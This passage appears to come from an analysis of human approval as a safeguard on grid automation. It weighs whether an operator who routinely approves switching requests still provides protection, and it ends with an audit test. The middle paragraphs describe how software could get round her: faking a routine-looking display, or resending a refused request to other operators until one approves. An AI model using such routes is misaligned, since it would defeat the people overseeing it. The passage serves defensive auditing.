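People disagree about how much protection someone who routinely approves requests provides. One view is that she is still an obstacle, even if she rarely thinks hard about a request. Somebody has to be at the substation to turn a key, so software can't close 300 breakers at once in the middle of the night without 300 people. She may also refuse for reasons the software didn't account for, such as a van parked beside the line. Participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment rejected so much correct advice that they were clearly not approving automatically.

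Even a low refusal rate adds up over a long plan. If a harmful plan needs 20 separate approvals and the operators independently refuse each one 10% of the time, the plan is fully approved 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

The opposing view is that the operator is a formality and the automation can steer her decisions. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, uses evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work to argue that when experts use even highly accurate systems, they verify less independently and become less likely to notice failures. Software that controls the operator's display could also make a dangerous request look routine. Her refusals would then no longer be independent of one another, because a false display that fools her once could fool her at all 20 steps.

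Requiring human approval is a weaker safeguard if the software can send a refused request to other operators. Suppose each operator would refuse a particular dangerous request 90% of the time, and the software can send it to ten operators in turn. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The first view seems right about speed and scale, since a key switch slows the automation no matter how little the keyholder thinks. But a utility that relies on her judgement to stop a dangerous closing needs all four conditions, and her refusal must also be final until somebody has investigated. The auditor can check whether refusals are final by having an operator refuse a request in the simulator and watching whether the software sends it to someone else.
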